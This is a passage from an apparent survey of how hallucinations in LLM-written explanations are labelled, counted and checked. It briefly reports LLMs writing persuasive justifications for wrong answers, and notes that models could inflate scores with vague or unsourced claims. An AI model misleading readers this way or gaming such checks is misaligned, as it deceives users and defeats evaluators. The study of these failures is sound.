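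Vázquez and colleagues scored detection systems on both kinds of label. One score measured how much the characters a system marked overlapped with those the majority marked. The other measured whether the system gave higher probabilities to characters that more annotators had marked. A system can do well on the first score and poorly on the second. The system that won the Spanish contest had the best overlap, 0.53, but the correlation between its probabilities and the share of annotators who marked each character was 0.01.

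The shares also let readers choose their own threshold. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, compared thresholds on 150 of the Chinese answers. The answers averaged 195 hallucinated tokens (the small units into which software divides text) at a threshold of 50%, 87 at 75%, and 30 when every annotator had to agree.

### Is disagreement noise?

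A majority vote makes most sense if each claim has one correct label and dissenting annotators have made a mistake. An experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this view. They asked 40 new participants to correct the answers instead of highlighting errors, and treated whatever the participants deleted as hallucinated. Average agreement per token rose from 0.462 to 0.756. Even when all the participants had to agree, 157 tokens per answer counted as hallucinated, about five times as many as with highlighting. Much of the original disagreement therefore seems to have come from the highlighting task, in which people had to decide where each error began and ended and could easily overlook one. The comparison isn't perfect, because the new participants could use Google or GPT-4o, whereas the original annotators had only Wikipedia.

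The best evidence for the opposite view comes from research on natural language inference, in which people answer much the same question as in a grounding check. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, showed each of 500 sentence pairs to 50 people, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was, given the first. If the disagreement were just noise, the ratings of each pair should cluster around a single value. After removing unreliable data, the researchers tested whether one cluster or several better predicted ratings that they had set aside.

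Most pairs showed a consensus, but 20% had a substantial second cluster. For example, people disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. Hiring more annotators wouldn't settle such cases, because the new ones would split similarly. More context didn't help either, as people in a second experiment disagreed more when they read a whole paragraph than when they saw single words or sentences. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that a longer text gives readers more chances to use their own knowledge, though they note that it also takes more effort.

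These results don't carry over directly to explanations. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski kept their instructions light because they wanted to know what people naturally infer, whereas guidelines for a grounding check are meant to limit differences in what annotators infer. A rule about common knowledge would probably resolve many of the disputes over how lenders regard debt by telling annotators what to assume, but applicants who read the explanation won't have seen the rule.

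Asking annotators for their reasons makes it easier to tell mistakes from legitimate differences. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 sentence pairs and explain each label. The same annotators later judged whether each explanation was a valid reason for its label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) adds that the second round was blinded and took place two months later. A label with a valid reason counts as legitimate variation, even if few people chose it, while a label without one is an error. By this test, an annotator who accepts the claim about short employment as common sense has made a mistake, but two annotators who interpret "such debt" differently may both have valid reasons.

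Annotators' reasons can also show that they agree less than their labels suggest. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, collected 1,415 explanations for 122 sentence pairs and found that people sometimes chose the same label for different reasons. One annotator might reject the remark about lenders because the inputs describe only a single applicant, which is a grounding problem. Another might reject it for a reason unrelated to grounding, such as thinking that a debt of 43% of income doesn't seem risky.

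The number of votes matters less if one valid reason is enough. *X-PARADE* (2023), which compares paragraphs across languages, treats a passage as inferable if any annotator found a way to infer it, since the others may have missed the inference. Applied to the ten claims, this rule would accept every claim that at least one annotator called supported, leaving only claims 7 and 9 as errors, the same two as under unanimity. Relying on one annotator is reasonable if they can show the inference, as with the 40% calculation, but too lenient if they overlooked an error.

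Researchers who regard disagreement as legitimate prefer to keep the whole distribution of labels, but three annotators can't estimate it well. They split two to one 75% of the time when the population is evenly divided, and 48% of the time when it is divided 80 to 20. ChaosNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, has 100 labels for each pair, which few studies of explanations could afford. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, tried to approximate those distributions by giving an LLM a few human labels and LLM-written reasons for them. The estimates were about as close as those based on human-written reasons. Such estimates could show which claims are likely to divide readers, but they would be a poor basis for a hallucination rate, because an LLM would be helping to decide how often LLMs make mistakes.

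Some disagreements disappear once the text is clearer. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) proposes writing out the possible readings of an ambiguous text before anyone labels it. For the remark about lenders, annotators could vote separately on each meaning of "such debt". If they still split on one meaning, the share of votes for each label is more informative than the majority label.

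## How often do models' explanations fail the check, and what changes the rate?

Published hallucination rates range from zero to more than half of the explanations or claims labeled. The rates vary partly because the LLMs differ, but also because studies use different forms of input, count different units and apply stricter or looser labeling rules.

### Explanations of a model's own answers

Ye and Durrett published early figures in 2022. They call an explanation factual if it is grounded in the text the model received, and consistent if it entails the model's answer. They used 250 test examples from each of three datasets.

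The simplest dataset consists of computer-generated puzzles. One puzzle includes the facts that Mary hangs out with Danielle, Danielle is a student, James hangs out with Thomas, and Thomas is a plumber. The question is who hangs out with a student. The answer is Mary, and the explanation should be the two sentences that show this. These explanations have a fixed form, so a program could check them. It counted an explanation as grounded if both sentences exactly matched sentences in the puzzle.

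| Model | Order | Grounded | Entails the answer | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (Meta) | explanation first | 77.2% | 47.2% | 30.0% |
| InstructGPT | explanation first | 72.8% | 64.8% | 58.4% |
| InstructGPT | answer first | 51.6% | 95.2% | 54.8% |
| text-davinci-002 (a later OpenAI model) | explanation first | 91.6% | 85.2% | 86.0% |
| text-davinci-002 | answer first | 83.2% | 96.4% | 81.6% |

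InstructGPT's explanations failed the check in 27.2% of puzzles when it wrote them before answering, and in 48.4% when it wrote them afterwards. For text-davinci-002, the failure rates were 8.4% and 16.8%. Answering first roughly doubled the rate for both models on the same puzzles.

Ungrounded explanations usually came with wrong answers, partly for a logical reason. If both sentences of an explanation are in the puzzle and together entail the answer, the answer must be right. An explanation of a wrong answer must therefore either include something that isn't in the puzzle or fail to support the answer. For example, a model that has already wrongly answered "James" can support that answer only with a statement that isn't in the puzzle, such as "Thomas is a student". When InstructGPT answered first, its explanations nearly always supported its answer, so its wrong answers tended to come with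 invented facts. Predicting that an answer was correct if its explanation was grounded, and wrong otherwise, was accurate in 89.6% of cases.

Ye and Durrett used this link to improve the answers. A program went through InstructGPT's five most likely answers to each puzzle and chose the first one with a grounded explanation, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

The link also means that a hallucination rate depends on how hard the questions are. For their second dataset, which contains questions about Wikipedia paragraphs mixed with misleading decoys, Ye and Durrett balanced questions that InstructGPT got right with questions it got wrong. They checked the explanations by hand and found that 20.4% were ungrounded when InstructGPT explained first and 30.8% when it answered first. Both rates would probably have been lower on easier questions.

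More than three-quarters of OPT's explanations passed the check, but fewer than half supported its answer. A grounded explanation can still be useless on these puzzles, because one that copies two irrelevant sentences counts as grounded.

The third dataset, E-SNLI, consists of sentence pairs like the one about the race dog. Ye and Durrett don't report a grounding score for it because the explanations often rely on common sense that annotators can't trace to the inputs or easily judge as true or false. They report only that 98.8% of InstructGPT's explanations supported its answers.

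*Explainable Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Bordea, 2025), a bachelor's thesis on four small open models, found that the models hallucinated much more often when they had to work out a fact-checking verdict themselves than when the prompt gave them the correct one. The models also tried to justify the opposite verdict when the prompt gave them that instead, so the benefit depends on the supplied verdict being correct.

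### Explanations of simulated agents

LLMs often have to explain decisions made by another system, and the format of the data they receive about that system can greatly change how often their explanations fail the check. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, using two simulated agents that search a grid of 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble, and a medic rescues victims, some of whom are under the rubble. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, explained individual moves, such as why the medic went east.

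The researchers treated each agent as a black box, recording what it did in different situations and training a decision tree to imitate it. A decision tree reaches a choice through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a neighbouring room contains rubble. The questions and answers behind each move form a path through the tree, and a template turns this path into text. The tree is a surrogate, so it only approximates the agent's real rules.

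For each explanation, GPT-4 received a description of the task, along with the decision path, five examples of situations and actions drawn at random from the agent's record, or no data on how the agent usually behaved.

The first study checked 30 explanations based on decision paths and compared them with explanations based on the other inputs. Of the 30, ten were about agents that followed the best policy, ten about agents that explored every room before helping anyone, and ten about agents that always went north. Zhang and colleagues counted two types of error, "factually wrong" statements and "incorrect assumptions". These don't correspond neatly to intrinsic and extrinsic errors, because a wrong assumption about the medic's goal might contradict the decision path or go beyond it.

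Decision paths led to the fewest errors. But for the agents that always went north, GPT-4 made fewer factual errors with no behavioural data than with raw examples. Zhang and colleagues say this is because its explanations contained fewer claims when it had no data.

A larger follow-up, *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), found the same pattern. The table gives hallucination rates for four of the study's seven situations.

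| Agent's strategy and situation | Decision path | Raw examples | No behavioural data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescues at once; the move fits either strategy | 5% | 38% | 32% |
| Explores first; the goal is several moves away | 15% | 50% | 60% |
| Explores first; the goal is one move away | 8% | 38% | 32% |
| Follows a fixed route | 5% | 57% | 30% |

Explanations based on raw examples had a higher hallucination rate than those written without data in three of these four situations. But the explanations without data were less informative. For agents on a fixed route, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 80% of explanations when it had the decision path, 5% when it had raw examples and none when it had no data. An LLM that explained every refused loan with "The lender refused the loan" would never fail a grounding check. A low hallucination rate therefore means little unless the explanations are also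 informative.

Many of the errors came from GPT-4's tendency to assume that agents would help victims as soon as they found them. When an exploring agent made a move that fitted either strategy, GPT-4 identified the strategy 90% of the time when given the decision path, but never when given raw examples or no data. Five examples apparently weren't enough to override the assumption.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. The accuracy figures come from 20 explanations per situation, but a hallucination rate of 57% can't be a share of 20 explanations, because each one would count for 5%. The rates would fit 40 judgements, perhaps two per explanation, in which case 57% would be the share of judgements, not of explanations. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) later added other LLMs and two other simulated environments.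 Its hallucination rates still come from GPT-4 in the search-and-rescue task, so they don't show whether newer models make the same mistakes.

### Explanations of feature attributions

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* tested cases closer to the loan example, measuring how often LLMs misreport a SHAP table. DeepSeek-V3 explained 100 predictions about outcomes such as exam results, credit and strokes. Each narrative covered the four features with the largest attributions. An automatic check compared the rank, direction and value given for each feature with the table.

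At least one of these was wrong in 31 of the 100 narratives, although the model reported 90.0% of ranks, 95.8% of directions and 99.0% of values correctly. Turning those percentages back into counts shows how much the unit matters:

| Unit | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole narrative | 31 of 100 | 31% |
| Rank of an item | 40 of 400 | 10% |
| Direction of an item | 17 of 400 | 4% |
| Value of an item | 4 of 400 | 1% |
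| All comparisons | 61 of 1,200 | 5% |

A headline could truthfully report either 31% or 5%. Even the rank figure needs care, because swapping two items counts as two errors.

The number of claims matters for the same reason. If each claim fails with probability *p* and failures are independent, an explanation with *k* claims fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each claim has a 3% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, the chance that an explanation contains at least one error is 14% with five claims, 26% with ten and 46% with twenty. An LLM that writes longer explanations will therefore look worse in a count of whole explanations, even if each of its claims is just as reliable. Real errors aren't independent, though. DeepSeek's narratives had 12 comparisons each and an error rate of 5% per comparison, so about 47% of them would have failed if errors were independent. Only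 31% did, because the errors clustered in fewer narratives.

The 31% covers only intrinsic errors, because the check detects only conflicts with the table. It leaves out additions such as the suggestion in one narrative that a football team's many fouls reflected a lack of discipline. However, the researchers generated the narratives four times and deliberately used the worst set, to leave more room for improvement. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often DeepSeek-V3 normally fails.

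Some of the errors resemble GPT-4's mistakes about the rescue agents. For one student, a lack of family support raised the predicted chance of passing. DeepSeek wrote that it lowered the chance, the effect most people would expect. The plausible falsehoods that Van den Bulck and colleagues describe follow the same pattern. A test set in which every attribution agrees with common sense would hide this weakness, because an LLM could often get the direction right without using the table.

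Letting an LLM revise the narratives lowered the rate sharply. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, received a list of the items that the check flagged, without the correct values. After two revisions, the number of faulty narratives fell from 30 to 3. (The starting figure is 30 instead of 31 because the LLM that read the narratives for the check didn't always extract the same information from the same text.) The same check supplied the feedback and the final score, so part of the drop may come from wording that is easier to check. In one revision, for example, Claude kept the vague phrase "slightly improved" but added that the item was the second most important.

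Asking for smoother prose can make an explanation less accurate, even though the instruction seems to concern only style. When the researchers added an LLM to criticise how well the text flowed, 28 faulty narratives remained in one version of the system and 25 in another. The critic sometimes suggested grouping similar items together, which put them in the wrong order, or reversing an item's direction so that it made more sense.

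### Strict and lenient counts in medicine

Medical studies show how much the rate depends on which inferences are acceptable. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), from the company Augnito, had an LLM write notes on 100 conversations between doctors and patients. These notes aren't explanations in the strict sense, but they include a likely diagnosis, which often goes beyond anything said aloud. Another LLM then judged every claim in the notes under two sets of rules:

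| Judge | Mean hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| LLM that accepts only explicit statements | 35.2% |
| LLM that accepts reasonable medical inferences | 9.1% |
| Human annotators | 10.4% |

The lenient rules allowed a note to suggest a peptic ulcer if the patient described burning stomach pain and took antacids, but the literal rules counted the same diagnosis as a hallucination because nobody had mentioned it.

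The change of rule doesn't account for the whole gap. The lenient judge could also look things up in medical databases and search the facts from all four sections of the note. The literal judge might reject a warning about penicillin in the treatment plan because the patient's allergy appeared in another section, which would be a fault in the procedure rather than a strict view of inference. The similarity between 9.1% and 10.4% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two judges can flag the same number of claims without flagging the same ones.

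The failure rate also depends on whether partial support counts as a pass. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether LLMs could back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotes. Among claims that came with a quote, the share that was fully supported ranged from 33.8% to 79.0%, depending on the model. When partial support was enough, most models passed for the vast majority of claims. A typical problem was a claim that combined several statements, only some of which were in the quote. Splitting such a claim before judging it would have produced several passes and one failure, instead of one failure under the strict standard or one pass under the lenient standard.

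The percentages also leave out claims for which the LLM gave no accurate quote. Suppose an LLM makes 100 claims and quotes a source accurately for 60, and the quotes fully support 45 of those. Its score is 75% if the researchers count only claims with accurate quotes, but 45% if they count all claims. *Verifiable by Construction* reports both kinds of score. If a paper reported only the first, an LLM could score higher by leaving its weakest claims without a source.

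Automatic flags need a human check before anyone counts them as errors. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), reviewers checked 606 flags that an automatic verifier had raised on answers about heart treatment. They found that 284, or 47%, were true hallucinations. The verifier was wrong in 235 cases, and the other 87 involved differences between sources or between versions of the guidelines. Counting every flag as an error would have about doubled the hallucination rate.

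Four configurations of the system often triggered the same flag, so the reviewers also grouped the flags into 160 entries. Only 37% of these entries were true hallucinations. The share is lower than for individual flags because true hallucinations tended to recur across configurations. Of the entries flagged in all four configurations, 56% were true hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged in only one.

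Few of the confirmed errors were outright inventions. Of the 59 entries with true hallucinations, 42% had a wrong numerical threshold, 24% misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation, and 10% had a made-up attribution. Most of these errors therefore seem closer to intrinsic than to extrinsic, though the study doesn't use those labels. An annotator who looked only for unfamiliar content would miss many of them, because only a number or a qualifier is wrong.

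Narrow checks can lower the measured rate. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) found no hallucinations in 135 letters that asked insurers to approve a treatment and explained why the patient needed it. The prompts were highly structured and supplied the clinical facts, so the LLMs had few gaps to fill. The paper warns that incomplete records could lead to more errors. The check also covered only drug names, clinical trials, patient data, diagnosis codes and insurers' policies, so a letter that used the right facts but exaggerated how urgently the patient needed the drug would have passed.

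### Rates that don't measure grounding

Some published hallucination rates come from checking explanations against something other than their inputs. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) checked every law and precedent that LLMs mentioned in their exam answers. For OpenAI's o3, 34.7% of these mentions were hallucinations. The rate fell to 30.8% when the prompt included example answers, and to 22.8% when it also included legal texts.

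This suggests that better inputs help, but the annotator compared the answers with actual law, so these rates measure factuality. An accurate reference to a precedent that wasn't in the prompt counted as correct, but it would count as extrinsic in a grounding check. The difference matters because the models relied heavily on memory, which was much less reliable for precedents (66.9% hallucinated) than for laws (14.8%).

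The lowest scores come from recommendation systems, which explain why a user might like a product. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (Kabongo and Guigue, 2025) tested six systems on Amazon products. On average, a reference text supported between 4.38% and 32.88% of an explanation's statements, depending on the system and the type of product. The reference came from the user's own review of the product, which the system had to anticipate, so the scores mostly measure how well the systems predict what a user will write rather than grounding. If a review praises a sweater's design and complains about its material, a correct statement that the sweater is warm counts as unsupported.

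Its results suggest that easier measures can mislead. The same explanations scored between 0.81 and 0.90 on BERTScore, a common measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, so an explanation can evidently sound very much like the reference while making different claims.

Other studies combine two standards in one label. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) counts a response as a hallucination if any claim in it lacks support in the input or is medically false. The resulting rate can't show whether the LLM made claims that a patient's record doesn't support or repeated an error in the record.

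### How many explanations are enough?

Even a well-defined rate is only an estimate, and many studies check too few explanations to make it precise. Suppose annotators find four failures in 20 explanations. The observed rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 42%. This comes from the Wilson formula, which works better than the usual textbook formula when samples are small or failures are rare:

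[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of explanations and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. It gives the following results:

| Failures | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 6% to 51% |
| 4 of 20 | 20% | 8% to 42% |
| 80 of 400 | 20% | 16% to 24% |
| 31 of 100 | 31% | 23% to 41% |
| 3 of 100 | 3% | 1% to 8% |
| 0 of 135 | 0% | 0% to 3% |

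Each group in the first search-and-rescue study had ten explanations (see the row for that size), which is too few to distinguish similar rates. The intervals for 31 and 3 faulty SHAP narratives are far apart, so the improvement after revision is very unlikely to be due to chance. The result for the 135 letters to insurers is compatible with a true rate of faulty letters of almost 3%.

These intervals assume that failures are independent, so they suit whole explanations better than claims from the same text. Treating the 1,200 comparisons in the SHAP study as separate observations would make the 5% rate look more precise than it is. The intervals also cover only sampling error, not mistakes by annotators or differences between the test set and real use.

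Comparing two good LLMs takes far more data than showing that one of them sometimes fails. If their true failure rates were 10% and 15%, researchers would need to check nearly 700 explanations from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 explanations from each, they would miss it about four times in five.

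## Do lay readers, experts and automated judges find the same errors?

A hallucination rate also depends on who checks the explanations. Trained annotators are slow and expensive, so researchers often turn to ordinary readers, experts or other LLMs. These checkers regularly disagree about which explanations are wrong, and most studies comparing them are small.

### Experts and lay readers

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (2025), Feustel, Rach and colleagues had nine AI experts and eleven lay readers rate the same answers. The answers came from 20 exchanges in which people had asked a system to explain its predictions about credit or diabetes risk. The system had answered from fixed templates, and the researchers had an OpenAI model write a new answer to each question. (They name the model as GPT-4.1 in one place and GPT-4o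 in another.) The raters scored both answers from 1 to 5. They were instructed to use only the information supplied and to treat anything absent from it as incorrect, however plausible, so even a true addition counted as an error.

The exchanges covered SHAP values, similar past cases, passages of medical or financial knowledge, and counterfactuals, which describe how different data would have changed the prediction. There were five of each. The average ratings for factual correctness were:

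| Kind of explanation | Experts: template | Experts: LLM | Lay readers: template | Lay readers: LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
| Similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| Domain knowledge | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |
| SHAP values | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |
| **All** | **4.54** | **3.82** | **3.59** | **3.79** |

Experts rated the templates significantly more correct overall than the LLM's answers. Lay readers gave the LLM a slightly higher average, but the p-value was 0.42, so a gap at least this large would appear 42% of the time if they saw no difference. This is weak evidence for Feustel and colleagues' conclusion that lay readers found the LLM's answers more accurate.

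The study gives only limited support to the idea that experts see through fluent text and lay readers don't. The two groups gave the LLM's answers almost the same average rating, 3.82 and 3.79. They differed mainly on the templates, which lay readers rated almost a point lower than experts did. Feustel and colleagues acknowledge that some templates were technical and clumsily worded, so lay readers may have marked down answers they couldn't follow.

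The SHAP answers fit the idea better, since experts rated the LLM's versions almost a point lower than lay readers did. Both groups still preferred the templates on correctness, although the difference wasn't statistically significant for lay readers. Without the SHAP answers, the overall gap between the experts' ratings of the templates and the LLM's versions shrinks from 0.72 to 0.44.

Many of the SHAP errors arose because the researchers had simplified the bar chart so that positive bars always pointed towards the good outcome. The prompt explained this, but the LLM sometimes followed the usual convention and treated blue bars as negative. These are intrinsic errors about direction, such as the claim that short employment counted against the loan applicant. For the domain knowledge explanations, the LLM only had to rephrase a passage of text, and experts found its answers as correct as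 the templates.

Technical faults make the SHAP ratings especially uncertain. Some participants could not see the charts, even though template answers referred to them with phrases such as "as you can see in the graph". A faulty form also let people skip ratings, so the researchers brought in extra raters for some kinds of explanation. The experts' average of 2.35 comes from only 20 ratings of five answers.

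Raters within each group also barely agreed about correctness. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.018 for experts and 0.036 for lay readers, even though the researchers used only the three most consistent raters in each group. Only three experts and four lay readers had completed all 20 exchanges, so there were few to choose from. Alpha for usefulness was much higher, at 0.556 for experts and 0.421 for lay readers.

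Averaging doesn't solve the problem. If single ratings have a reliability of α, the average of *k* ratings has a reliability of roughly

kα / [1 + (k − 1)α]

With six experts and an alpha of 0.018, the reliability of their average ratings is about 0.10. The averages can still show that experts rated the templates higher as a group, but they are nearly useless for identifying which answers contained errors.

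The rating scale probably contributed to the disagreement. An answer with four correct statements and one wrong direction might get a 2 from someone who thinks the error ruins it and a 4 from someone who counts the correct statements. Feustel and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no judgements might work better. Alpha also tends to be low when scores vary little, which may have lowered the experts' alpha because they gave most templates high marks. This can't explain the lay readers' alpha, since their average scores were well below the top of the scale.

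### Can readers spot an error?

Ratings of correctness don't directly show whether readers notice a particular mistake. Zhang and colleagues tested whether readers do in a 2025 study of search-and-rescue agents. Twenty-nine university students watched animations of an agent's moves without knowing its strategy, then predicted its next move. They then read an explanation, marked any false information or illogical reasoning, and predicted again. In a separate task, they compared pairs of explanations and said which was more helpful.

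The researchers then used logistic regression to test whether participants were more likely to report an error when an explanation contained a hallucination. This method expresses the relationship as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that participants reported errors equally often in explanations with and without hallucinations.

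The estimated coefficient, 0.482 (an odds ratio of 1.62), wasn't significantly different from zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably detect hallucinations and that developers should prevent them instead of relying on users to catch them.

The data are too imprecise to establish that. The coefficient has a standard error of 0.942, so the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is

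e^(0.482 ± 1.96 × 0.942) = 0.26 to 10.3

To see how wide this is, suppose that participants wrongly report errors in 20% of the explanations that have none:

| Odds ratio | Share of hallucinated explanations in which they report an error |
|---|---|
| 0.26 (lower end) | 6% |
| 1 (no ability to tell) | 20% |
| 1.62 (estimate) | 29% |
| 10.3 (upper end) | 72% |

The results are compatible both with readers who are worse than useless and with readers who catch nearly three-quarters of the hallucinations. Narrowing the interval to between 0.5 and 2 would have taken about seven times as much data, even if the estimate had been exactly 1.

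The task also differed from a grounding check because participants couldn't compare the explanation with the decision path behind it. They had seen the agent's moves but generally not the path. A loan applicant is in much the same position, so the study is relevant to how people read explanations in practice. It is weaker evidence about what people could find if they had the inputs.

Preference ratings are a poor substitute for asking whether a text contains errors, because readers may notice a problem and not mind. In interviews, some participants recognised that an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but still liked it as much as the alternative, or more, because it would have been valid for another agent. Participants overall had no significant preference between explanations based on decision paths and those based on raw examples, although the decision-path explanations helped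 them predict the agent's moves far better.

### True statements in support of a wrong answer

An explanation can mislead readers without containing a false statement. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) studied explanations that LLMs had written for wrong answers to 500 common-sense questions. For each question, they chose a wrong answer that was only slightly worse than the right one. Three paid online raters scored each explanation 1, 3 or 5. They also rated how convincing the wrong answer was before and after reading the explanation.

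| Model that wrote the explanation | Convincing before | Convincing after | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 | 4.68 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 | 3.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.74 | 3.84 | 4.04 |

All three increases were statistically significant, but those for Claude and GPT-3.5 were tiny. The correctness ratings are high, considering that every explanation supported a wrong answer.

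The raters weren't necessarily careless, though. One question asked what the government sometimes has too much of. GPT-3.5 justified the wrong answer, "trouble", by saying that governments sometimes have too much trouble dealing with various issues, which can impede progress. That is true, so a rater checking each sentence would find little to object to. The explanation is flawed because it includes only considerations that favour one answer. Ajwani and colleagues didn't count the false statements independently, so we can't tell from their ratings how many the raters missed.

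The first column also suggests that the groups of raters differed. Raters gave these scores for how convincing an answer seemed before they read an explanation, so the choice of LLM shouldn't matter, yet the averages range from 2.96 to 3.74. That gap is larger than the effect of any of the explanations. It makes concluding that GPT-4's explanations were more accurate than Claude's risky, though it doesn't affect the comparison of before and after.

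Ajwani and colleagues also had three open-weight LLMs rate the explanations. On the same correctness scale, GPT-4's explanations averaged 1.39 from Vicuna, 2.98 from Mixtral and 4.54 from WizardLM. Each LLM gave Claude's and GPT-3.5's explanations almost exactly the same average as GPT-4's, while the human ratings varied by 0.82. The automated ratings seem to have depended much more on which LLM gave them than on the explanations.

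### Comparing an explanation with a table

Automated checking is hard to avoid in large studies. Van den Bulck and colleagues had five LLMs explain 400 decisions under three conditions, producing at least 6,000 narratives. The most dependable automated method for explanations of this sort is a fixed rule that compares each one with the table of attributions.

An LLM extracts the details from the narrative, and a simple program looks them up in the table. For "Short employment counted against the applicant", the LLM would record a negative direction for length of employment. The table has +0.05, so the program would report an error. How plausible the sentence sounds can't affect the program's check, because the program receives only the extracted details.

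The rule has to allow for text that leaves something out. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, a missing value counts as correct, so the accuracy for values is

(values that match the table + values not given) / all items

This is reasonable, since a narrative doesn't have to repeat every number. But it also means an LLM could score 100% by replacing every number with "high" or "low", even if it used the wrong word each time.

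Checking numbers also requires a rule for when two of them match. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a study of LLMs and company accounts, converts both numbers to the same scale and rounds them to the coarser of the two precisions. Under such a rule, "$1,230 million" matches "USD 1.23 billion", and "about 43%" in the loan explanation would match the exact 42.857%. The rule wouldn't help with "exceeds 40%", which the inputs support even though the two numbers differ.

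Most mistakes in this method happen when the LLM reads the narrative. In an example from *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, the wording left the order of importance unclear, and Llama 3.3 recorded the wrong ranks while four other LLMs read the text correctly. Such mistakes lead the program to report errors in faithful narratives. The researchers tried to reduce them by having five LLMs read each narrative and taking a majority vote on what it contained. This improved the results for four of the five LLMs tested as writers, but not for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

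Their study didn't look for faulty narratives that the check had passed, because checking all the unflagged narratives by hand was impractical. They relied instead on an earlier test in *How good is my story?*, which shuffled the SHAP values among the items before an LLM wrote the narrative, so that the text would almost certainly be wrong about the real table. The check flagged all of these narratives. It also flagged 8 of 60 others, and *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* calls the flags on faithful narratives false alarms.

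Shuffling a table is an easy test, though, because it usually creates several errors and the check needs to find only one. A check that catches each error independently with a probability of 70% would flag 97% of narratives with three errors but only 70% of those with one. A fairer test would change the direction of only one item.

### Entailment models and LLM judges

For claims that don't correspond to a cell in the table, such as the remark about lenders, researchers use an entailment model or prompt an LLM to judge them.

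An entailment model is trained on pairs of texts with NLI labels and can assign the same labels to a claim, given the inputs. But much of the training data is short sentence pairs like the one about the race dog, and someone would first have to turn the loan table into sentences. The model would also have to treat an attribution of +0.05 as pushing towards approval.

SelfCheckGPT, a widely used detection method, samples several answers to the same question and checks, optionally using entailment, whether they are consistent with the original answer. It assumes that invented details change from one answer to the next. Chen and colleagues tested a version with three extra answers. On questions from *RAGTruth*, it found over 90% of the answers with hallucinations, but it flagged more than four times as many answers as contained one. Answers can differ for harmless reasons, such as which details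 they include. The method would also miss a hallucination that the LLM repeats every time.

A prompted judge is more flexible, because its instructions can include the same rules that human annotators follow. Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge whether answers were consistent with the supplied documents. Measured against human labels on their own benchmark, it was right 74.9% of the time. That is close to the 77% accuracy of their individual annotators after training, although the annotators had a harder task, choosing among four labels for each sentence.

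The judge flagged 82.1% of the answers that contained a hallucination, but only 60.1% of the answers it flagged contained one. It therefore flagged about 1.37 times as many answers as actually contained a hallucination (82.1 / 60.1). About 35% of the answers in the benchmark contained a hallucination, so a study that relied on this judge would have reported a hallucination rate of about 48%.

Researchers can correct for this if they know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Let *f* be the share of texts the judge flags, *h* the share of faulty texts it catches and *a* the share of good texts it wrongly flags. The true rate is then

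(f − a) / (h − a)

For Chen and colleagues' judge, *h* is 0.82 and *a* is about 0.29. If it flagged 40% of a new set of explanations, the true rate would be only about 20%. The correction works only if the judge makes mistakes as often on the new texts as on the old ones, which is a strong assumption. The judge did noticeably worse when the supplied documents were longer than 5,000 characters, so values of *h* and *a* measured on short documents wouldn't apply to long ones.

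The errors in the test set also have to be realistic, because a judge that does very well on deliberate errors may only have learned what those look like. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a small LLM to detect hallucinations and measured its F1 on three datasets. It scored 0.996 on HaluEval, for which researchers had asked an LLM to write wrong answers. On RAGTruth and the team's own benchmark, where the hallucinations had occurred naturally, it scored 0.671 and 0.663.

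Claims that require calculation are another weak point. *FAITH* tested whether LLMs could use the tables in company reports to restore numbers hidden in the text. GPT-4.1 restored 93.9% of the numbers that appeared in a single cell, but 72.7% of the 22 that had to be calculated from two different quantities, which is the kind of calculation needed to check whether debt exceeds 40% of income. The second figure is rough because the sample is so small. Gemini 2.5 Pro restored 95.5% of the same 22, so the weakness depends heavily on the model, and the best current LLMs are considerably stronger than any of those tested here.

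### Agreement among judges

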